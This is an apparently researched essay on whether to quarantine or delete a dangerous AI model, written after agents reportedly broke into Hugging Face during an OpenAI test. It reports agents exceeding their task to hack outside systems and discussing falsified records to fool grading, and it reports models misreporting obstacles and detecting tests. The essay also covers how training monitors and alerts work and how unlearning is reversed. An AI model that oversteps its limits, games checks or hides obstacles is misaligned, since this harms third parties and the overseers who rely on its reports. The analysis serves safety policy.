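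The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that the largest planned runs were still on hold, and OpenAI confirmed eight days later that its largest run was. OpenAI paused partly because of the break-in and partly because it had begun to suspect that GPT-6 Astra had critical hacking abilities. But the break-in alone made a wide pause sensible. If the fault lay in the training methods or the research network, other models probably had it too, and locking up one model would not have helped much.

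OpenAI also changed what its staff must do when an alert comes in. Automated monitors now read the reasoning and actions of its strongest models during training and tests that involve tools. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

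The new rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, staff seem to have asked whether the evidence was strong enough to justify stopping the test. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that nothing was wrong, which they could hardly have done when they had just traced the alert to real and unexpected activity. If the alert had counted as severe, the test would probably have stopped that day.

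An hour from detection to pause is about the right scale. In July the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrative control across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. The provision for responding at any hour also matters, because the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends.

The rule has weaknesses. Staff who receive many false alarms may get used to dismissing them within the half hour. The rule also depends on the monitors detecting the problem. OpenAI says its present monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, but it had already tuned them to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, so they may do worse on a new kind. Monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. To deal with unanswered alerts, OpenAI is building a system that ends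 a test automatically if nobody responds.

### What investigators could learn without the model

Quarantine prevents the people who most need to understand the model from using it. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. They spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August, talked to nine of its researchers and used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. But they could not query Internal Model 1, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either.

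In July METR had set out the conditions for a thorough investigation of such an incident, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises them. The investigators at OpenAI met only some of these conditions.

| What METR asked for in July | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not Internal Model 1 |
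| Complete transcripts, or the test environments themselves | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a small part |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, because the agreed scope left out the training |
| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data | Nothing, for the same reason |

METR learned a great deal from the transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised that breaking into Hugging Face was not part of their task but went ahead anyway, while a few refused. When agents discussed falsifying their records, they were trying to fool the automatic marking, and METR saw no case in which they said they aimed to fool people.

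Even these findings are less firm than one might expect from the number of transcripts. Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. That model had taken part in the incident, and METR found that it often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators could check only a sample of its work.

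Transcripts record only what a model did in the situations it met, so somebody has to run it to find out what it would do in others. For example, the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, which suggests that hopeless tasks drove much of the misconduct. To check, an investigator could give Internal Model 1 only tasks that it can solve and see whether it still breaks the rules. An investigator could also raise the stakes in a sealed copy of the test to see whether the model would do something worse than break into a company.

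OpenAI ran one experiment of this general kind after the incident. It found that a model's tendency to attack computer systems outside its task could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. OpenAI does not name the model, and if it was not Internal Model 1, the result is only indirect evidence about how Internal Model 1 would behave.

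The finished weights are not enough to establish where the behaviour came from. OpenAI searched its saved training records and found that agents had probed their surroundings increasingly often during one of the training runs behind Internal Model 1, and that the scoring had sometimes rewarded them for it. Training is therefore a likely cause, but to confirm this, researchers would have to repeat part of it without the suspect tasks and see whether the behaviour still appears. For that test, a company would need to keep the training data and an earlier checkpoint as well as the final version of the model.

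The quarantine explains only some of what METR could not find out. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. Those questions would have been outside the investigation's scope even with access to the model.

OpenAI also had a good reason to keep everyone away from the model in late July, when it was still rebuilding the systems that the agents had broken into. That reason gets weaker as the repairs proceed. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a LessWrong post about METR's findings, could see no good reason to shut out OpenAI's own researchers permanently. OpenAI has not said that the ban is permanent, and its technical report allows for models to return to use case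 by case, under close monitoring and on restricted networks. A few approved investigators could question Internal Model 1 on machines with no outside connection. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so OpenAI has time to set up those machines if it does not delete the model first. But if nobody can ever run the model, researchers will learn no more from it than if it had been deleted, and OpenAI will still have to guard the weights.

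On 26 August OpenAI still described the weights as quarantined. It had moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies it found elsewhere and begun to change the encryption keys. It did not say whether it would eventually delete Internal Model 1 or let anyone study it.

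## Telling the model apart from the knowledge that produced it

Deleting Internal Model 1 would leave OpenAI with the staff and code that produced it. A company deciding what to destroy therefore needs a list of everything that could cause the harm or help someone rebuild the model.

### An inventory, from easiest to hardest to destroy

| Item | What destroying it would take | What can happen if it is left |
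|---|---|---|
| Running instances | Shutting them down and revoking their passwords and keys | The model goes on acting |
| Weights | Erasing every copy, backups included, or destroying the only key to encrypted copies | Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model |
| Earlier checkpoints | Finding and erasing every version saved during training | Someone can finish the training again for part of the original cost |
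| Models distilled from it | Erasing the company's own, and getting other owners to erase theirs | Imitations keep some of the abilities |
| Training data and environments | Erasing collections that other models may also need | A builder can repeat the training with the same material |
| Code and records | Erasing software, logs, notes and the results of failed experiments | A builder can skip the first team's mistakes |
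| Staff skill | Nothing acceptable; contracts and new assignments only slow its use | Experienced people can recreate much of the rest |
| Published ideas | Nothing would do it | Any competent team can start from them |
| The fact that it is possible | Nothing, once people know | Rivals can invest without fearing that the goal is out of reach |

A training environment is an automatically scored practice task, such as breaking into a simulated computer network. Developers use these environments for reinforcement learning.

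The order is only rough, because a company can delete a distilled model from its own servers in minutes but can do nothing about one that a rival has published.

To use the list, a company would record who holds each item, how many copies exist and which other models depend on it. An outsider can fill in some of this for Internal Model 1. The instances have stopped, the weights and known checkpoints are in quarantine, and the training records survive. OpenAI never released the model, so outsiders had little chance to distil it.

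Weights and checkpoints belong to one model or one family, but a company uses its data, code and staff for all its models. If it erased all its training code to prevent one dangerous model, it could not make safe ones either. It can still choose which items to keep or delete, much as the Roman Senate kept Mago's books on farming. For example, the training environments that sometimes rewarded OpenAI's agents for probing their surroundings need repair or deletion whatever happens to the weights, because they could teach the next model the same habit.

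The last item in the table matters because it removes an uncertainty for competitors. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, but every rival could learn from the company's remarks about the model that a large improvement in completing tasks was achievable.

### Whether a technology can be uninvented

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that staff skill can disappear without anybody destroying it. They started from a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge, which Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes. Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols and pass on in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could, so people mostly learn it by practice and from colleagues.

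MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that designing a nuclear weapon takes both written knowledge and judgement gained through experience. If design work stops, and the last experienced designers retire or die without training successors, the documents will remain but nobody will have the judgement to use them well. Nuclear weapons would then be uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense". A country that wanted them again would have to do something closer to inventing them than copying them.

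The idea was topical because the United States had stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, and each year fewer of its designers had taken a weapon from first sketch to full test.

Part of the evidence came from the original bomb project. The physicists expected the hard part to be making enough plutonium or enriched uranium, and thought the bomb itself would be simple. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because the work would be too easy. The sociologists wrote in The Independent that Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

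Later bomb programmes also support this, though less clearly. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs but did not test their copy until 1949. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, which did the job in a little over two years, but Britain still took more than five years from its decision in 1947 to its first test. But the Soviet Union and Britain also had to build reactors and make plutonium, so the dates do not show how much of the delay came from missing skill.

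An American experiment in the 1960s suggests that skill matters less. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, recruited three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons. They had to design a credible weapon using only unclassified material, and did so within about three years. This is strong evidence that published physics is enough to design a weapon, but weaker evidence that it is enough to make one, because the three never had to shape explosives or handle plutonium. When they wanted to test an idea, they described the experiment on paper, and experienced staff worked out the result.

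Other requirements for a bomb may be scarcer than skill. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists some of what a country needs, including nuclear material, processing plants, money and institutions that can manage a huge construction project. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, which would also require changes to the materials, the institutions and the meaning people attach to the weapons.

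Nobody knows whether MacKenzie and Spinardi were right, because nuclear weapons design has never stopped everywhere. After American nuclear testing stopped in 1992, the laboratories kept designers employed and relied on computer simulation instead. North Korea learned to make a bomb and tested its first in 2006.

### How much AI skill exists only in people

AI developers have tacit knowledge too. An engineer who has watched many large training runs may be able to tell whether a sudden jump in errors will correct itself or ruin weeks of work. Researchers also learn which small experiments to trust before spending millions on a large one. Published papers leave out much of this knowledge and most failed attempts.

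Still, far more of the skill of training a model is written down than in bomb-making. Building a bomb from even a perfect drawing takes a machinist who can work plutonium, but a computer carries out most of the instructions in a training program. A second team with the same code, data and chips can expect to produce a similar model without rediscovering the method. Software also records settings and results automatically, so a well-run company has a written history of decisions that earlier engineers would have kept in their heads.

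AI now also does part of the work of developing AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety rules, a model met that threshold if it helped each researcher about as much as a very good mid-career engineer would.

Some of the skill that used to leave with employees is therefore now in model weights, which are easy to copy. A company that deleted a dangerous model and lost half its researchers might recover quickly if it still had another model that could write training code and repair failed runs. But if engineers stop practising because models do the work, they may gradually lose the skill, and deleting those models would then set the company back further than it would today. So a company should list the models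 that helped to build the dangerous one, even if they are harmless themselves.

The bigger obstacle to uninventing frontier AI is competition. MacKenzie and Spinardi imagined designers everywhere stopping until no experienced people were left. Several companies are training frontier models now, and their staff get more practice every month. If one of them deletes a model, the skill needed to make another does not fade. It might fade during a general halt of many years, but even then the code would survive unless somebody destroyed it too.

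### Japan's cyclotrons

In November 1945 the US Army destroyed cyclotrons in Japan that could not have done the harm the Army wanted to prevent. A cyclotron uses a magnet to keep charged particles moving in a widening spiral until they are fast enough to change the atoms they hit. According to the RIKEN Nishina Center's *About The Nishina Center*, the physicist Yoshio Nishina built Japan's first cyclotron in 1937 at the research institute RIKEN. Scientists used the radioactive sodium and phosphorus it made to study how living things process food.

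Nishina also ran a wartime project for the Japanese army to make a uranium bomb, but it never came close to making one. His team tried to separate uranium with a device that used heat, and Allied bombing destroyed that device in April 1945, according to the Nuclear Museum. After the surrender, Allied forces seized the project's papers.

In October Nishina asked the occupation authorities to let him use his cyclotrons for biology and medicine. They agreed, but then referred the matter to Washington, which withdrew the permission. An order to destroy every cyclotron in Japan followed, issued in the name of the Secretary of War. Soldiers took RIKEN's machines apart and dumped them in Tokyo Bay, and destroyed the cyclotrons at Osaka and an unfinished one at Kyoto. Nishina's request had drawn attention to his machines, and other Japanese scientists then avoided any work that might look like a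 violation.

*ORDERED FROM ABOVE*, a newspaper report from Tokyo, carried a statement from General MacArthur's occupation headquarters that the decision had come from higher authority. The apparent reason was that the Japanese were not allowed to do war-related research. Secretary of War Robert Patterson later conceded that the destruction was a mistake. Officials in the American bomb project had drafted the order and sent it in his name without asking him.

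Scientists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the United States had enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, called the destruction a "wanton and stupid" crime against mankind. Time reported that they compared it with Germany's burning of the Louvain library in both world wars. They said that anyone who could not tell a research machine from a naval gun should not be in authority.

The Oak Ridge scientists knew that cyclotrons had some connection with bombs. One plant there had separated uranium in more than a thousand machines developed from the cyclotron. But it took a plant of that size to produce enough uranium for a weapon, and occupied Japan had only a handful of laboratory cyclotrons, so destroying them did almost nothing to prevent a Japanese bomb.

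The destruction did hold up research, though the delay of about seven years was mostly due to the occupation's restrictions. Nishina died in January 1951, before RIKEN had a cyclotron again, but his colleagues and students still knew how to build one. Later that year Ernest Lawrence, the American inventor of the machine, visited Japan and encouraged physicists there to rebuild, and RIKEN finished a small cyclotron in 1952.

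Someone in Washington seems to have reasoned that because cyclotrons belonged to nuclear physics, and nuclear physics led to bombs, the cyclotrons should be destroyed. A frightened company or government could do the same with AI by deleting every model with some skill at hacking, including those that hospitals and banks use to find their own security weaknesses. Before destroying anything, the company or government should ask whether it could do the harm by itself, or would make it much easier to build something that could.

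### What connects GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra

A company also has to know which of its other models came from the dangerous one. A model's name is a poor guide to its origin, as OpenAI's GPT-6 series shows.

OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back because of deception and overreach. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done, and it sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. In a statement included in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026), Jain, the head of safety systems, said it is difficult to keep a model within the limits of its task without it becoming lazy and giving up at the first obstacle.

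OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. It is tempting to assume that the second model is a repaired version of the first, but OpenAI could have made it in other ways:

- It could have continued training GPT-6.1 Astra until the faults became less serious.
- It could have returned to the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra and carried out the later stages of training differently.
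- It could have used a different base model.

OpenAI said in September that it would keep using the same base for later versions of GPT-6, so the third possibility is the least likely. OpenAI's statements then do not settle which of the other two is right. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, calls GPT-6 Astra the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI compares the two in its safety results. This is weak evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra descends from GPT-6 Astra, because a company would naturally compare a new product with the last one its customers could use.

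The version number does not identify a model either, since two models can evidently share the number 6.1 and have very different fates. In October OpenAI published safety results for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra has a fault that resembles one of GPT-6.1 Astra's. In the results Mowshowitz quotes, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this under "Blocker Deception". The resemblance could mean that one model came from the other, but rewarding models for finishing difficult tasks may also produce the same fault in models that share only a training method.

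The effect of deleting GPT-6.1 Astra in September would have depended on how OpenAI built GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI started from the finished weights of GPT-6.1 Astra, deletion would have forced it to build the new model another way, and perhaps delayed it. If it went back to the base model, deletion would have made no difference to GPT-6.2 Astra. To control the spread of a fault, a company needs to record which weights it starts from each time it trains a model, and it should test every model that shares a base or a training method with the faulty one.

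Mowshowitz doubts that such tests will be enough. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of detecting when it was being tested, and he argues that equal scores therefore mean developers are falling behind. He may be too pessimistic, because a model can detect a test and still behave the same way outside it. But his argument is a good reason not to clear a related model on test scores alone.

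### Removing one ability and keeping the rest

A company might not have to choose between keeping and deleting a model if it could remove only the dangerous knowledge. The two main ways to try this are data filtering, which removes dangerous material before training so that the model never learns it, and unlearning, which trains a finished model further until it no longer shows the knowledge.

Unlearning is much cheaper, but it often hides the knowledge without removing it. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che and colleagues (2025) restored knowledge that leading unlearning methods were meant to remove. This took at most 16 steps of further training, each a small adjustment of the weights. A model could hardly learn a whole subject from scratch in 16 steps, so most of the knowledge must still have been there.

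Filtering dangerous material out of the training data lasts longer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, after removing text related to biological weapons. When they then tried to teach the models the missing material, the filtering held up through as many as 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models also did no worse at unrelated tasks. However, they could still use dangerous information when it was supplied to them, so a model that can search the internet may regain some of what was filtered out. These models were also much smaller than frontier models, and larger ones may be better at working out what is missing.

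In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested a method between the two. They steered knowledge of a chosen subject into a particular set of weights during training, then erased those weights. Their model needed seven times as many steps to relearn the subject as one put through a standard form of unlearning. This method comes closer than any other to deleting part of a model, but the developer has to plan it before training, and the team tried it only on small models.

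None of these methods is a good remedy for a frontier model that has just turned out to be dangerous. Filtering its training data now would mean training a new model, and if the company used unlearning, someone who stole the weights could soon retrain the model to restore the dangerous knowledge. Unlearning is more useful when customers can reach the model only through the company's own service, because they cannot retrain it unless the company lets them. In either case, the original weights still exist, and the company has to guard or delete them.

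Hacking skill is also harder to filter out than knowledge of dangerous biology. A model can be good at most jobs without knowing much detail about dangerous viruses, but one that writes and corrects software well already has much of what a hacker needs. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%.

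The filtered model failed twice as often, which is an improvement. But Moonshot's previous model had scored 33%, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the new model's gain. The 90.5% score presumably came from a version trained on the full data, and if Moonshot still has that version, it needs to be listed separately in the inventory. The company published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so anyone with enough computing power can now try to teach the model what Moonshot left out.

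## Estimating how long destruction would delay the capability

A company that deletes a dangerous model prevents nothing for ever, because somebody will eventually build another with the same abilities. What the company gets is a delay. Rebuild time is how long after the destruction the same capability exists again, in anyone's hands, and it is the shortest of three times:

- the time the owner takes to build the capability again
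- the time the nearest rival takes to reach it
- the time until a surviving copy surfaces

The delay is the shortest time anyone would need to regain the capability, because a single source is enough to bring it back. If OpenAI needed a year to replace a deleted model but Anthropic reached the same capability in three months, the world would be without it for three months.

How long the owner would take to rebuild the model depends on what it deletes. A company that keeps the base model has to repeat only the later stages of training, which might take weeks. If it deletes the base model as well, it needs months. A thief's rebuild time is the hardest to estimate, because it is zero if the thief already has the weights, and the company may not know about the theft.

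Nobody has yet measured how long it takes to rebuild a deleted frontier model. The best-documented attempts to delay a capability by destroying it are military, and in those cases the length of the delay often depended less on the destruction than on what happened afterwards.

### German disarmament after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles, which the Allies imposed on Germany after the First World War, limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft and submarines. Allied inspectors oversaw the destruction of surplus weapons and stayed until January 1927.

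German officers and companies kept up their skills abroad. The army trained pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union from 1925 to 1933 and tested tanks near Kazan. Krupp, the steel and arms company, worked on guns with the Swedish firm Bofors. With secret help from the German navy, German shipyards set up a design office in The Hague, where engineers stayed in practice by designing submarines for countries such as Finland and Turkey. In June 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could have submarines again. The German navy commissioned its first one eleven days later, having collected the parts in advance.

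Germany rearmed openly in 1935, sixteen years after the Treaty of Versailles, but it did not need that long to rebuild. Hitler's government began in earnest in 1933 and could fight a major war by 1939. Most of the earlier delay came from inspectors, a shortage of money and governments that didn't want to risk another war. If any of these had gone sooner, Germany would probably have rebuilt its tanks sooner.

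The economist John Maynard Keynes, who had resigned from the British delegation in protest, called the settlement a "Carthaginian peace" in *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919). He objected mainly to its economic terms, arguing that Germany could not pay what the Allies wanted and that trying to make it pay would ruin Europe.

Étienne Mantoux, a French economist, replied in *The Carthaginian Peace, or the Economic Consequences of Mr. Keynes*, published in 1946 after he died fighting in Germany. He pointed out that Hitler had spent several times as much on rearmament each year as Keynes had thought Germany could pay in reparations. He also blamed Keynes's book for persuading people in Britain and America that the treaty was too unjust to enforce. His comparison is weaker than it looks, because Germany could pay its own arms workers in marks but had to earn foreign currency to pay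 the Allies. His argument about enforcement is stronger, because the treaty's military limits worked for about as long as other governments were willing to enforce them.

Keynes's phrase "Carthaginian peace" fits the Treaty of Versailles badly. In 146 BC Rome destroyed Carthage and its people, whereas the Allies left Germany its factories, engineers and government. Versailles was much more like Rome's treaty with Carthage in 201 BC, which also limited the enemy's forces and required payments for decades.

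Like Germany in the 1920s, a company that deletes a model and promises not to make another still has the staff and methods to do so. The company itself would therefore be without the model for as long as it kept the promise, plus the few months it would take to rebuild.

### Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied nuclear reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. The raid achieved its immediate aim, since Iraq never rebuilt the reactor.

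The longer-term result was much less clear. Braut-Hegghammer (2011) writes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist". It also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, enriching uranium in secret, partly with the kind of machine that Oak Ridge had used during the Second World War. The programme was grossly inefficient, but Braut-Hegghammer concludes that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years after the attack.

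The most quoted figures for the programme's growth come from Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected. He said it grew from 400 people and $400 million before the attack to 7,000 people and $10 billion after it. These figures may be unreliable, because other claims he made about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war turned out to be wrong. But there is little doubt that the programme grew. United Nations inspectors who entered Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War were surprised at how large the secret programme was.

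Defenders of the attack reply that Iraq never got a bomb. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* quotes and disputes Amos Yadlin, one of the Israeli pilots, who claimed that the Iraqi and Syrian programmes were never fully resumed. His claim is hard to accept for Iraq, which pursued a larger programme after the attack than before. A better defence is that the attack closed the plutonium route, and that war and inspections ended the other route before it produced a weapon.

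Whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on what Iraq would have done with the reactor. Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and if Iraq had tried, France would probably have noticed and stopped supplying fuel. If so, Israel destroyed a reactor that was unlikely to produce a bomb and made Saddam Hussein more determined to have one. But nobody in 1981 could be sure that France would act. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, but it may have been closer to a bomb by 1991 than it would have been without the attack.

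Someone could make the same mistake with AI by counting only the time needed to train an identical model. They might overlook a quicker way to get the same ability, or a slower way that the owner now pursues with far more money.

### Other nuclear sites, and Iran since June 2025

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which governments targeted nuclear sites in countries without nuclear weapons. The results have varied a good deal. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos wrecked the equipment at Vemork, in German-occupied Norway, that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. The plant was working again within months, and the Germans gave up production there only after an American bombing raid that November. Syria never rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. It had relied on North Korean help to build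 the reactor, had few people who could have started again alone, and was in a civil war four years later.

The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* finds that the record does not support the claim that air strikes always achieve their aims. Strikes may halt a programme for a time, but they can also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. Its main concern is countries with advanced nuclear abilities, which fits the contrast between Iraq and Syria. A country that already has the necessary knowledge can respond to an attack by building a better-hidden programme.

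Iran has that knowledge. In June 2025 Israel, and then the United States, bombed its nuclear sites over twelve days. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known working enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. In the following weeks, a leaked American intelligence assessment put the delay at months, while the Pentagon said one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said that Iran could be enriching uranium again within months and that nobody could undo its knowledge.

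Seventeen months later, nobody outside Iran can say with confidence who was right. The IAEA, the United Nations agency that inspects nuclear sites, has not been able to return to the bombed sites. Iran had also told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which inspectors have never visited. The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant* quotes the agency as saying it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

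Before the attack, Iran had about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. That estimate dates from 13 June 2025, and in September 2026 the IAEA could not establish how much of this uranium Iran had or where it was, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, brought more strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

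The missing uranium matters more than the broken machinery because enriching uranium to 60% is most of the work of reaching weapons grade. A country that still has the material needs far fewer machines to do the rest. An overlooked checkpoint would similarly shorten an AI developer's work. The strikes also deprived the attackers of much of their information. Inspectors visited Iran's declared enrichment plants until June 2025, and without those visits it is very hard to estimate how long a delay the bombing caused.

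### How fast the cost of the same ability falls

Copying an old AI model's abilities mostly takes money for computing, and less of it every year, whereas a bomb programme needs rare materials and large plants.

Suppose that a model cost C to train and that the cost of training another with the same abilities falls by a factor g each year. After t years the cost is C/gᵗ. A group with a budget of B can afford it once that cost has fallen to B, which happens after:

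t = ln(C/B) / ln(g) years

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the group's budget also grows by a factor of b each year, ln(g) becomes ln(g × b) and the wait is shorter.

Researchers disagree widely about g. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that three estimates are close to one another. An older one from the research group Epoch AI is that the computing needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from better methods at about 3, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4. A more recent Epoch AI article, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, puts the figure at several times a year, possibly ten or more.

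The lowest figure comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), in which Patel and Han trained small models with the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or about 1.9 times as efficient each year.

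At the other end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the least computing any model has used to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about 60 a year. The figure rests partly on weights that the author chose by judgement, and some models that used little computing may have got their scores by distillation from models that used more. But someone trying to reproduce a dangerous ability would be willing to use distillation too, so a measure that includes it is relevant here.

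The table applies these estimates to an invented case, a model that cost $500 million to train.

| Estimate | Yearly factor g | Wait with $50 million | Wait with $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.9 | 3.6 years | 7.2 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Amodei | 4 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| Epoch AI, higher figure | 10 | 1 year | 2 years |
| MIRI | 60 | 7 months | 1.1 years |

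These estimates mostly measure computing, while the formula uses costs in dollars. Chips also provide more computing per dollar each year, which shortens the waits. If better methods cut the computing needed by a factor of 3 each year and chips provide 1.3 times as much computing per dollar, the cost falls by a factor of 3.9 each year.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements that do little for small models help large ones a lot. The models that Patel and Han trained used at most 10¹⁹ calculations, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used several million times as many, so a figure of 1.9 from small experiments is probably too low for frontier models. Imitators with little money would also gain less from the newest methods, because they cannot afford large enough training runs.

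The price of using AI is falling even faster than most estimates of the fall in training costs. For a fixed test score, it drops by a factor of 13 a year, according to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. Using 13 in the formula would be a mistake, because the figure measures what customers pay per answer, not the cost of training. It is more relevant to what happens once the capability is back. Whoever trains a smaller model to match the deleted one can probably run it cheaply, whereas a thief with the original weights has to run a large, expensive model.

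### How far behind the open-weight models are

Waiting for costs to fall may be unnecessary if someone releases a comparable model for free. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time between each major open-weight model's release and the earlier day when a public closed model first reached the same score.

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
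| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, when it was still the best open-weight model. Measuring the gap on release day therefore makes open-weight models look closer than they usually are.

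Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculates 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open software and might prefer a small gap, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

The lag also depends on the ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months for hacking, which is the more relevant figure for a model like GPT-6 Astra. Anyone considering deletion should look for a measurement of the ability that worries them. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may be training on the public questions, deliberately or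 not, in which case the private tests measure the lag more accurately.

All these lags are measured from the day a closed model became public. A laboratory often has a model for weeks or months before releasing it, so the time from the model's creation to the first comparable open-weight model is longer. If the laboratory never releases the model, nobody outside can distil it, so imitators may take longer still.

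### Faster progress in pretraining

Rebuild times may be changing, because in 2026 OpenAI's base models began to improve much faster. The company's chief scientist published a record of its pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the expensive early stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69.

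*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyses the figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same portion of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. On the new trend, a laboratory four months behind has a loss about 0.05 higher, a difference that used to represent more than two years of progress.

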